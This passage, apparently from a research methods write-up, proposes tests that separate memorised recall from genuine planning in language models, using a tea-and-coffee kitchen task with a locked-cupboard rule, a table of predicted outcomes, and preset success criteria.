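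A second set of problems would help distinguish adaptation from planning. Each problem would have three unusual rules, and one, two or three of them would affect the plan. The shortest valid plans would all be the same length, so only their distance from the usual plan would vary.

The table gives the results to expect under each explanation, using the tea and coffee example.

| Comparison | Verbatim recall | Recall by goal | Recall with adaptation | Planning |
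|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cup of tea" becomes "some tea" | The plan may change with the wording | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Tea becomes coffee | Coffee steps from some text, which may not fit | Usual coffee steps | Usual coffee steps | Valid coffee steps |
| The kettle locks the tea cupboard, and the goal is tea | Usual order, so the plan often fails | Usual order, so the plan often fails | Tea bag first, if the repair traces effects | Tea bag first |
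| The kettle locks the tea cupboard, and the goal is coffee | No change because of the lock | No change because of the lock | Little change | Little change |
| The kettle locks an empty cupboard, and the goal is tea | No change because of the lock | No change because of the lock | Little change | Little change |
| More of the three rules affect the plan | Nearly always fails | Nearly always fails | Success falls as more steps have to change | Success falls much less |

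Researchers should fix the criteria before they run the test. For example, they could count the results as evidence of an action model if the plan is valid in at least 75 per cent of runs when the lock matters, and the order of steps changes by less than five percentage points when it doesn't. The share of valid plans would also have to be well above the share of ordinary-kitchen plans that happen to satisfy the rule. If most failures repeat the usual plan unchanged, that favours recall by goal. If the model moves the tea bag whenever a prompt mentions a lock, even one on an empty cupboard, it is probably reacting to the word without working out what the lock affects.

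To interpret failures, the researchers could test the necessary skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did. They could ask the model which cupboards are locked after a given step, and have it put a set of steps in order when it already knows which must come first. If it does each task correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve about 81 per cent of problems that need both skills. A score of 40 per cent on those problems would suggest that it has skills it doesn't use, whereas poor results on the separate tests would suggest that it lacks them.

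Each model should also take the test with and without written reasoning. It might give the usual tea steps when it answers directly but list removing the tea bag first when it reasons in writing. That would be evidence of recall in direct answers and of an action model in written reasoning. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.
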